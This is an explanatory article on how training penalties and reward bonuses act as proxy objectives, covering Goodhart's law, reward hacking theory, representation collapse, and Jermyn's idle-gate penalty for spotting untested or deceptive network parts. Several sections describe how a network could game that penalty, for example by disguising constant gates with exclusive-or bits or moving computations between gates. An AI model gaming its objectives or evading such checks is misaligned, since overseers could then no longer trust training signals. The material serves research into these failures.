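# When a training penalty is satisfied by a degenerate solution: regularisers and reward bonuses as proxy objectives

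## What a regulariser asks for, and what it can get instead

In machine learning, a regulariser (or penalty) is a term that designers add to the training loss to favour some solutions over others, regardless of how well they fit the data. Designers often use one to get a property they cannot specify directly. For example, nobody has a formula for "informative features", so designers pick a statistic that usually accompanies them and penalise the network when that statistic has the wrong value. The statistic is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the property the designers want. Designers add bonuses in reinforcement learning, such as extra reward for exploring, for the same reason.

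Training sometimes yields a degenerate solution, which scores well on the stated objective but lacks the property the objective was meant to produce. In a well-known robotics case, researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace such results to specifications that leave out a criterion, here that the red block's top should stay above its bottom.

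### The training objective

With a regulariser, the quantity that training minimises has two parts:

L(θ) = L_main(θ) + λ R(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The main loss L_main measures how badly the network does its task. R is the regulariser, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts relative to the main loss. At λ = 0 the regulariser has no effect, and at a very large λ the main loss hardly matters. An objective can have several penalties, each with its own weight. For example, *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains world models (networks that predict how a scene will develop) on a task loss plus two weighted penalties.

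The most familiar regulariser is weight decay, where R is the sum of the squared parameters. The designer wants a simple function that will generalise to new data, and uses small weights as a proxy for simplicity.

Gradient descent minimises L by computing its slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of examples. Under weight decay, the penalty's slope for a parameter θᵢ is 2λθᵢ, so each step pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. A weight stays large only where the main loss's slope counteracts this pull.

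L contains the proxy R but not the designer's reason for choosing it. Even with weight decay, the penalty can fall without the function becoming simpler, as the designer intended. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal passing through them to a standard size. Halving all the weights that feed such a layer cuts their penalty to a quarter, but the network computes the same function as before.

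### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. The damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, with long tails (rare but very large discrepancies) favouring the strong form.

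Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
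- Causal: someone intervenes on the system in a way that breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric and leaves learning where it was.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the metric, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The first three variants apply to any penalty. Extremal and causal effects matter most for contrived solutions. Gradient descent searches far outside the range of networks that shaped the designer's intuition, and it adjusts the parameters that produce the statistic, so it can move the statistic directly, much as the teacher moves the grades. The adversarial variant requires a trained system that itself manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set that variant aside on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, but warned that this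 could change, so a designer who trains a capable agent today can't safely assume the same.

Could a careful designer find a proxy that is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the question an exact form for reinforcement learning. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

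J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must clean each room either every day or never, but becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, earns an average of 0.6 from both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

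This is an instance of their main theorem. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, one rises and the other falls along some direction, and there is always a stochastic policy a small step that way.

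The theorem has limits. A non-trivial unhackable proxy does exist on a finite set of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects slightly. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never reach the policies that would exploit it. The theorem is about rewards, so it applies directly to a bonus but only by analogy to a regulariser, which may be a statistic of a whole batch with no linear structure. Even so, a designer should assume, until shown otherwise, that some solution improves the penalty at the goal's expense, and look for it.

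### Collapse and the contrived solution

Entropy, mutual information and hash functions help to describe what can go wrong. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a binary label that takes the same value nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a label that never varies has none. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, scrambled output. The same input always gives the same output, a tiny change to the input changes the output unpredictably, and across many inputs the outputs spread evenly over the possible values.

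Suppose a designer has unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs and wants a network to sort them into two meaningful groups. The network assigns the labels itself, and the main loss measures how well its predictions match them. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) points out that putting every image under one label trivially minimises such a loss, and it requires groups of equal size to prevent this. A softer version penalises unequal use of the two labels with R = 1 − H(Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022), the entropy of cluster sizes is the most widely used safeguard of this kind.

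One rule that satisfies the penalty ignores the animals and adds up the pixel values, which are whole numbers. It assigns one label if the sum is odd and the other if it is even. The sum is odd for about half of ordinary photographs.

| Labelling rule | Share of the commoner label | Entropy of the label (bits) | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for every image | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Cat or dog, equal numbers of each | 50% | 1 | 0 |
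| Cat or dog, nine in ten are cats | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Odd or even pixel sum | about 50% | about 1 | about 0 |

The top row is collapse, the simplest degenerate solution, in which the output is the same for every input. Training favours it when the penalty is too weak. The constant rule has a main loss of zero and a penalty of 1, so its total is λ. If sorting by animal has a main loss of 0.3 and the animals are equally common, its total is 0.3, so collapse has the lower total whenever λ is below 0.3. If nine in ten of the animals are cats, the threshold rises to about 0.64, because correct sorting then incurs some penalty too. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a robot-control model with a penalty on low variance. A positive penalty weight rules out collapse only if some other solution has a lower total.

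That condition concerns the minimum of the objective, which a training run may not reach. In one configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, all ten runs collapsed without a penalty, and five of ten still collapsed with it. They applied the penalty to the network's final output, after a layer that subtracts the batch average. This subtraction removes whatever all inputs share, so the penalty provided no gradient to reduce a shared component in the earlier layers that was much larger than the differences between inputs. They also tried penalising an earlier layer directly, at five weights from 0.03 to 3, with three runs each. Eleven of the fifteen runs ended well. In the other four, the representation degraded or collapsed at small weights, or the penalty outweighed the task objective at large ones.

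The parity rule in the bottom row of the table fails differently. It meets the penalty in full, but in a contrived way. Brightening one pixel by a single step flips the label, so two photographs of the same cat, taken a second apart, are as likely to land in different groups as in the same one. The solution is hash-like because its outputs vary with the input in a scrambled way that carries no usable meaning.

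Raising λ doesn't help here, because the parity rule and the balanced cat-or-dog rule both have a penalty of about zero. A network that computed parity exactly would match its own labels perfectly and have a lower main loss than the intended grouping. Where cats outnumber dogs, raising λ makes the problem worse, because the correct grouping has a penalty of 0.53λ while the parity rule's penalty is almost zero.

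The penalty cannot distinguish the two rules because the share of each label is a marginal statistic, computed from the overall distribution of outputs without regard to which input produced which output. Randomly shuffling the labels among the photographs would not change it. Replacing the penalty with mutual information, which does depend on how inputs and outputs are paired, would still not fix the example. Under the parity rule, the pixel sum determines the label, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov, 2023) describes maximising mutual information as favouring "decisive" and "fair" predictions, and the parity rule's predictions have both properties.

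The example shows only that the penalty permits the parity rule. Gradient descent might not find it, because parity over many inputs is notoriously hard for ordinary networks to learn. The worry is that training could find messier functions of the same type. In the discussion of the idle-gate penalty, one commenter guessed, without experimental evidence, that a network trained to satisfy it would end up as a "nasty hash-like mess".

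### Why the second failure is harder to notice

During training, engineers watch a log of the main loss and the penalty. In the cat-and-dog example, collapse is visible there at once, because the penalty stays at its worst value of 1 and a count of the labels shows only one in use. The main loss alone would be misleading. *JEPA Policy* (2026) reports an experiment on a robot-control network in which removing one part of the objective made the remaining prediction loss fall by 97.7 per cent within 1,000 steps, while the representation shrank towards a few dimensions. A statistic that measures variety in the representation detects this shrinkage.

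With a hash-like solution, the same log looks perfect. The penalty falls to zero and stays there, the network uses both labels regularly, and the main loss may be low too. A network that had learned to tell cats from dogs would produce the same curves. Because the designer added the penalty to guard against bad solutions, a low penalty seems reassuring, but training has guaranteed only that the penalty is low.

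Statistics that are not part of the objective can mislead in a similar way if engineers compute them on the training data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's outputs vary. In its language model, the effective rank rose to between 494 and 545 on training data, which would normally suggest a rich representation, but fell to 1.57 on held-out data.

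## A first case: penalising parts of a network that are never used

In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed the idle-gate penalty mentioned above, which penalises parts of a network that stay idle throughout training. The penalty is simple enough to work through by hand, and Jermyn and several commenters publicly debated how a network might satisfy it without doing what he wanted.

In *Training Trace Priors*, Jermyn argues that parts of a network that never run during training are suspect, because they have not been tested. Suppose an image classifier has a component for recognising cats but is trained only on photographs of dogs. If the cat component never activates, it does not affect the loss, so gradient descent cannot correct it. The component could then do anything when the classifier is shown a cat. Jermyn was mainly concerned about deception, and he accepted that a network that behaved well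 only during training might also satisfy the penalty.

### The penalty on single gates

Jermyn worked with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. A gate fires when it outputs 1. The penalty uses the circuit's trace, a record of every gate's output on every training example.

He wrote the penalty as a prior, meaning a weight that sets how strongly to favour each possible circuit before looking at how well it fits the data. Taking the negative logarithm of this weight turns the prior into a regulariser, with a low penalty for favoured circuits. The first version was

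weight ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) ln pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the fraction of training examples on which gate i outputs j, and j is 0 or 1. The exponent adds up the entropies of all the gates, here with natural logarithms. A gate that fires half the time doubles the circuit's weight, and one that fires nine times in ten multiplies it by 1.38. A gate that never changes leaves the weight as it was. Jermyn exempts wires that supply fixed inputs, since a circuit may need some constants to do useful work.

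This version already has an easy degenerate solution. Every balanced gate doubles a circuit's weight, so adding balanced gates that lead nowhere could raise the weight indefinitely. Jermyn notes a related problem, which is that the weights of all possible circuits don't add up to a finite total, so the prior can't be used alone. He therefore treats it as an addition to another prior, such as one that favours small circuits.

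He also saw that the entropy version would punish sensible designs. If a classifier has separate parts for cats and dogs, and dogs are rare in the training data, the dog part will rarely fire. The penalty then counts against the classifier for being modular. Jermyn warned that a network under strong pressure to perform well might respond by obfuscating its calculations. His remedy was to penalise only gates that almost never change:

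weight ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j)ᵐ)

The formula penalises uneven gates less as the exponent m increases. The table gives one gate's share of the penalty, which is the sum over both outputs.

| How often the gate fires | Penalty at m = 2 | Penalty at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Always | 1 | 1 |

At m = 2 the penalty on the nine-in-ten gate is almost as large as the penalty on the constant one, but at m = 20 it is small. Jermyn ultimately wanted each gate to give each output at least q times over the last N training samples, where q is much smaller than N. A larger q is more cautious because it requires more examples of a gate in both states before the designer trusts that gate.

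The formula only approximates this rule, and Jermyn's suggested m of about log(N/q) is much too small. With N = 1,000 and q = 10, a gate that fires on 990 samples just satisfies the rule, so its penalty should be close to zero. Jermyn's suggestion gives an m of about 4.6 and a penalty of 0.95. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 requires an m of about 300, or three times N/q.

Even with a good choice of m, the penalty discourages some abilities that a designer may want to keep. Jermyn later gave the example of a physics simulator in which pairs of particles interact under certain conditions. If some pairs never interact in the training data, the penalty favours a simulator that leaves those interactions out. That simulator would fit the training data perfectly but fail when one of those pairs interacted. Likewise, a classifier trained only on dogs would lose any ability it had to recognise cats.

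### The dog classifier

One commenter objected that the penalty would interfere with ordinary learning, and gave the example of a classifier that is given only photographs of dogs. The task should be trivial, because the correct output is always a probability of 1 that the photograph shows a dog.

However, a neural network starts training with random weights, so it doesn't give a constant answer. In the commenter's illustration, it might put the probability of a dog at 1 per cent for one photograph, 25.78 per cent for the next and 99.76 per cent for a third. Each neuron fires on an arbitrary share of the photographs, almost never exactly half, and the neurons' activity is correlated. The network therefore incurs the 50/50 penalty before it has learned anything.

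Learning the task means damping some neurons and boosting others. The commenter expected these changes to conflict with a regulariser that pushes every neuron towards firing half the time. If the penalty weight were large enough, the network might never learn the task. Otherwise, it might make no progress until it found a way to scramble its internal activity that kept firing rates at the level the penalty required while the output moved steadily towards "dog". On this account, every network has to satisfy the penalty before it learns anything substantial, and by then the penalty no longer favours the networks Jermyn wanted over the ones he didn't.

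Jermyn replied that he agreed about the direction of the incentive but was unsure how strong it was. He also found the example puzzling, because if part of a circuit always gives the same output, he would rather replace it with a constant wire. The commenter answered that gradient descent can't make that replacement, because no single step turns a large random network into one constant. The commenter guessed that a network that satisfied both the task and the penalty would compute a "nasty hash-like mess" that merely happened to be independent of its input on average.

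Jermyn then conceded that the 50/50 version "breaks for exactly the reasons you say". He said he had started with it because it was simpler, but didn't endorse it. He preferred the rule with q and N because it doesn't force firing rates towards half when the data are uneven. He also concluded more generally that a prior over circuits doesn't translate directly into a regulariser for neural networks. Someone who samples whole circuits according to the prior finds the constant wire at once, but gradient descent has to reach it from a random start and may do something more contrived along the way.

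The preferred rule counts firings, and a count changes in whole steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The commenter had left the rule out of the argument for this reason. Jermyn had suggested strengthening all the weights that lead out of a neuron on the first q occasions when it is active and the first q when it is inactive, using only the most recent N samples so that activity early in training would eventually stop counting. When the commenter suggested an evolutionary search instead, which needs only a score for each candidate network, Jermyn agreed that it would be cleaner. They never worked out whether the dog-classifier objection applies to this version.

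For an ordinary neural network, the conflict may be milder than the commenter suggested. Each neuron has an adjustable threshold. Setting it at the median of the neuron's input makes the neuron fire on half of the photographs, whatever feature it responds to. Lowering the output neuron's threshold far enough makes the network answer "dog" every time. The hidden neurons then satisfy the 50/50 penalty without any elaborate scramble, though the output neuron has to be exempt because its correct value is constant. The solution is still degenerate, because the hidden neurons fire on arbitrary features and have no effect on the answer, so making them active has not vetted them. This doesn't establish whether gradient descent would settle on this solution, a hash-like mess or something else.

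### Hiding a constant behind a varying bit

A circuit can disguise a constant gate with very few extra gates. The exclusive-or operation outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a gate fires on all eight photographs in a small training set, and the circuit also computes a bit from the pixels that is 1 on four of them. This bit could be the parity of the pixel sum or any other detail that varies between photographs. The table shows the result of combining the constant gate with two such bits, A and B.

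| Gate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Bit A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Original gate, exclusive-or with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Bit B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Original gate, exclusive-or with B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
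| Fires when A and B match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 |

The original gate incurs the maximum penalty of 1. After the exclusive-or with A, it fires exactly half the time and receives the minimum penalty. The circuit loses nothing, because the output gate can apply exclusive-or with A again to recover the constant, but the gate's activity is no more meaningful than before.

Jermyn's preferred rule makes the disguise even easier. With N = 1,000 and q = 10, the bit needs to be 1 on only ten photographs, so the disguised gate can give its constant answer on the other 990.

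The first comment on *Training Trace Priors* described a version of this trick for a whole network. The network has two halves, and each neuron in one half does the opposite of its partner in the other. For every input, the network picks at random which half does the real computation and discards the output of the other. Each neuron gives the true value half the time and the reverse the other half, so it fires on about half of the inputs whatever it computes. The random choice could come from the input, for instance from a highly variable feature that people can't see.

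Jermyn agreed that the construction works but didn't find it especially troubling, because it doubles the size of the circuit and a penalty on size would discourage such explicit duplication. He worried more about implicit versions that might need only a few extra gates, and the exclusive-or trick shows that his worry was reasonable. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, the mirrored design needs another 1,000, while disguising 20 constant gates with one shared bit needs about 20 more, plus the gates needed to compute the bit and undo the disguise.

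A network can also avoid the penalty by moving a computation between gates. Suppose the dog classifier contains a test for cats, which always comes out negative in training. If the test runs on one gate for some photographs and on a different gate for others, and other work fills those gates the rest of the time, every gate gives both outputs. Yet nothing that depends on a positive test result has ever run. Jermyn raised this problem himself and called it very big, since moving a computation around adds little complexity.

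He later described how it could arise without any pressure to evade the penalty. A network might learn to work as an interpreter, with repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program, because this would let it build on higher-level operations. If the program contains a loop that runs longer for some inputs than others, the unit that carries out each later step depends on the input. The penalty applies to the units, although the designer wanted assurance about the program. One commenter wondered whether weight decay would remove unused machinery of this kind, which again depends on how training proceeds.

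A network with no idle parts can also behave in new ways. Another commenter imagined a network that trains only on sums of single digits in ascending order, such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 5, and later answers 12 when given 10 + 2. It may produce this answer with the same algorithm, running on the same gates. The answer is correct, but a harmful response to an unfamiliar input could arise in the same way. Exercising a gate in both states does not show how it will act in combinations that training never produced.

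### Checking gates together

A natural repair is to look at several gates at once. Jermyn proposed this in a follow-up, with the formula

weight ∝ exp(−Σ_g Σ_s p_g(s)ᵐ)

where g runs over every group of k gates, s runs over the 2ᵏ possible combinations of their outputs, and p_g(s) is the fraction of training examples on which group g gives combination s. With k = 1, this is the formula for single gates.

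For pairs, k is 2 and the possible combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If two constant gates both use bit A as a disguise, they agree on all eight photographs, so only 00 and 11 occur and the check can detect the problem. If one gate uses A and the other uses B, each combination occurs twice, as it would for two unrelated gates, so the check finds nothing wrong.

The check on pairs has practically no effect when the exponent m is large. At m = 2, the pair that shares a bit has a penalty of 0.5, against 0.25 for the pair with independent bits, but at m = 20 both penalties are below 0.00001. A large m puts almost no penalty on rare outputs, as Jermyn intended for single gates, but it also puts almost none on combinations that never occur. A designer who wants to catch shared bits needs a small exponent, or a rule that every combination must occur at least q times.

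One more pair of gates could reveal the disguise, because bit A has its own gate, which always has the opposite value to the constant gate that A disguises. The last row of the table shows a circuit that avoids this. It drops the two disguised gates and keeps only A, B and a gate that fires when A and B match. Any two of these three gates show all four combinations equally often, so no pair reveals the constant. But an odd number of the three gates fires on every photograph, so an output gate that takes the exclusive-or of all three is always 1.

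A check on triples would catch this, because only four of the eight possible combinations occur. But a circuit of 1,000 gates has 166,167,000 triples, compared with 499,500 pairs, and a random sample of a million triples would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including any particular one. The same trick works with four gates, using three independent bits and a fourth gate chosen so that the exclusive-or of all four is constant. This requires one more bit from the circuit, but the designer then has about 41 billion groups of four to check, roughly 249 times the number of triples.

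The amount of data also limits the size of a group. A group of k gates has 2ᵏ possible combinations, and a designer needs at least that many examples to estimate how often each occurs. Jermyn therefore caps k at the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples. Eight photographs allow groups of up to three gates, and a million allow groups of up to 19.

Checking gates jointly also penalises redundancy. Programs often do the same calculation in two places, which can make them easier to read or modify. The two copies always agree, so half of the possible combinations of their values never occur. A check on pairs can't distinguish a genuine duplicate from two constants disguised in the same way. Jermyn thought that penalising duplicates might favour networks that are harder to interpret and harder for training to modify. A network could even avoid the penalty by scrambling one copy with an independent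 bit, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

Jermyn also considered compressing the state of the whole circuit into a few numbers. The designer would divide the space of their possible values into small cubes and penalise a circuit whose training examples fall into only a few of them. This takes much less computation than checking every group, and the compression can ignore duplicates. But it might also leave out parts of the circuit because they never ran in training, and those are the parts the penalty is meant to find. He didn't think any of these variants solved the basic problem.

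### Neuron coverage as a target

The closest experimental evidence comes from software testing. Engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program that their tests run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons whose activation passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for reasons much like Jermyn's, since a neuron that no test activates has not been checked.

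Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied what happens when a regulariser increases neuron coverage. They started with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. They added a penalty to the attack's objective, with weight λ, on the difference between each layer's activations and a uniform distribution. Like Jermyn's first version, the penalty favours evenly spread activity, but it changed the test inputs and not the network's weights. The experiment therefore shows how neuron coverage behaves under optimisation, but can't show what a network would learn if trained with the same penalty.

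They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using two kinds of attack. Each suite started from 100 images with every class equally represented. The regulariser did raise coverage, by 17 per cent on average at a threshold of 0.2. The researchers then measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of a good test suite:

- Defect detection, the share of the altered images that the network got wrong.
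- Naturalness, how realistic the altered images were according to two standard scores.
- Impartiality, how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes.

For each quality they calculated 64 correlations, covering different networks, attacks and thresholds. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations with coverage |
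|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The penalty also interfered with the attack. With λ at zero, the attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images on average. The rate fell with each increase in λ, to 35 per cent at the largest value, 100,000. Some suites had high coverage and still fooled the network every time, so the conflict is avoidable, but putting more weight on coverage generally meant finding fewer errors.

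Harel-Canada and colleagues found an easy way to satisfy the regulariser. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they measured that 8s normally activate the most neurons on average. They then altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40 per cent, but the network now classified 45 per cent of the images as 8s. The optimisation had pushed many images towards the digit that activates the most neurons, which raises coverage without testing a wider range of behaviour.

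This result shows that skewed predictions are a possible solution, but not that they are the usual one. Of the 64 correlations with impartiality, only a third were negative, and most were weak in either direction. The evidence on naturalness is stronger, although for one of the two attacks more than half of the results were not statistically significant. When the researchers ran two earlier coverage-based tools on driving scenes, many of the resulting images kept their original labels even though they were completely white and nobody could have told from them which way to steer.

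Even a perfect coverage score would leave most of a network's behaviour untested. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both activates both neurons. The tests could then omit a vehicle without a sign, a sign without a vehicle, and an empty road. A network of n on-or-off neurons has 2ⁿ possible activity patterns, and the one in which every neuron fires gives full coverage by itself. Jermyn's rule is stricter because it also requires each gate to be off some of the time, but two photographs with exactly opposite patterns would still satisfy it at q = 1.

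Other studies questioned whether coverage was the reason testers had found errors with it. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the adversarial search that accompanied high coverage was more likely the reason. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with a larger model and higher-resolution images, confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided methods uncover fewer defects than gradient-guided ones. However, it also found that retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods had exposed, so coverage-guided methods do find some weaknesses that gradient-guided methods miss.

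Researchers have since designed more elaborate measures, such as Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023. NLC uses the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. It averages the absolute values of these numbers within each layer, then adds up the layer averages. It is therefore similar to Jermyn's check on pairs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found several faults in NLC in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*.

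Adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC therefore ignores any input that would lower the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. The last layer also supplied over 89 per cent of the total in every case they examined. Because the score adds up absolute values, two layers whose neurons are correlated in quite different patterns can get the same score.

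NLC has no upper limit either, so a tester can't tell when to stop. It would have a more serious flaw as a training bonus, because training could greatly raise the score without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a layer's outputs by ten multiplies their variances and covariances by a hundred, and the next layer can undo the change by dividing its weights by ten. This problem doesn't arise when testers use NLC to choose tests for a finished network, and Kim and colleagues accept that the measure may still help to guide automated test generation.

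They recommend judging coverage measures by how the measures respond to test sets that differ in their ability to reveal faults, whether real or deliberately planted. In their own small trial, they made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images exposed 46. NLC's designers had assumed the altered set was weaker because the alterations didn't change the original network's predictions.

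## Listing every solution the penalty accepts

Before training starts, a designer can work out a penalty's accepted set, which contains every solution, intended or not, that gets the penalty's best score. A few lines of reasoning were enough to show that Jermyn's idle-gate penalty accepts a constant gate disguised with an exclusive-or. Much of this work carries over to other penalties, because most penalties use the same few statistics.

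### What a scramble leaves unchanged

In the cat-and-dog example, shuffling the labels among the photographs left the penalty unchanged, and the same holds for every marginal statistic. If f is a network that does exactly what the designer wants on N equally common inputs, and π is any permutation of those inputs, then

R(f ∘ π) = R(f)

for any penalty R that depends only on the distribution of outputs. N inputs have N! permutations, so for every good solution the accepted set also contains a vast number of scrambled ones. Each of the usual statistics also ignores some further changes.

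| Statistic | Other changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a label | Renaming the labels |
| Variance of each output | Adding a constant, flipping the sign, or shuffling each output separately |
| Zero covariance with equal variances | Any rotation of the space of outputs |
| Mutual information between input and output | Any invertible rewriting of the output |

Shuffling doesn't change mutual information either. As with the parity rule, it equals the entropy of the output for any network without randomness.

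Such a penalty can accept thousands of solutions even on a small dataset. Suppose there are 16 photographs, eight of cats and eight of dogs, and the penalty requires two groups of equal size. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the photographs, which gives 6,435 distinct splits because swapping the names of the two groups makes no difference. In every split, the group label carries exactly 1 bit about the photograph. All the splits fully satisfy the penalty, but only one separates the cats from the dogs.

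| Make-up of one group (the other is the reverse) | Number of splits | Information about the species (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of one animal, 0 of the other | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 64 | 0.46 |
| 6 and 2 | 784 | 0.19 |
| 5 and 3 | 3,136 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 2,450 | 0 |

About 87 per cent of the accepted splits are in the bottom two rows, where the group reveals almost nothing about the animal.

The penalty rules out some of the 32,768 ways to divide the photographs into two groups, a count that includes leaving one group empty. Picking a single split from 32,768 takes 15 bits, of which the penalty supplies about 2.35. The other 12.65 have to come from the main loss, the network's architecture and the training procedure. With 1,000 photographs, the number of equal splits exceeds 10²⁹⁹.

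### Equal information, unequal usefulness

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested how much this remaining freedom matters. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained a separate encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, for each half. Training maximised an estimate of the mutual information between the two lists. To measure how useful the result was, they trained a linear classifier to name the digit from the encoded top half. The same classifier working from raw pixels was right about 85 per cent of the time.

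One experiment used encoders that are invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information is the same whatever its parameters, and every setting is optimal. Training still raised a linear classifier's accuracy above its level on raw pixels. When an encoder with the same architecture was instead trained to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, accuracy fell well below the raw-pixel level, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. The paper also gives the example of a PNG file, which keeps every detail of an image, though a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels. The classifier's accuracy depends on how much information an observer with limited computing power can extract, which mutual information does not measure.

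Since the true mutual information never changed, it cannot explain the gain in the first experiment, which Tschannen and colleagues attribute to the estimator. The estimator gives only a lower bound and relies on a critic, a function that scores how well a top half and a bottom half match. The bound rises when the critic can tell genuine pairs from random ones, and a simple critic can do this only if the encoders present the relevant features in a simple form. With a more flexible critic, one of the two estimators they tried gave a tighter bound, but the classifier's accuracy barely exceeded its accuracy on raw pixels. They also trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to the same value of the bound, and the convolutional ones gave clearly better accuracy, even though both kinds reach about 94 per cent when trained with labels.

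Ordinary training avoided the useless encoders in the accepted set because the estimator was crude and the architecture was suitable. A designer who replaces either with something more powerful may lose this protection.

### Why matching two views invites collapse

Penalties of this kind are most common in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data. In one large family of methods, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), an encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of d numbers. Training makes the embedding of one view predictable from that of another. The views may be two random crops of a photograph, or a video frame and the next. Two crops usually share a subject and differ in detail, so the designer hopes the encoder will keep the subject and drop the detail.

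As in the cat-and-dog example, a constant output makes this prediction perfect. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that a constant encoder reaches a loss of zero, the lowest possible, when the loss consists only of squared distances between matching embeddings. The paper distinguishes this from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but only along a few directions, and from semantic impoverishment, in which they fill many directions but a classifier can do little with them. Any of these can occur without the others. An explicit penalty on the embeddings' geometry targets dimensional collapse but, as the paper notes, does not constrain their content.

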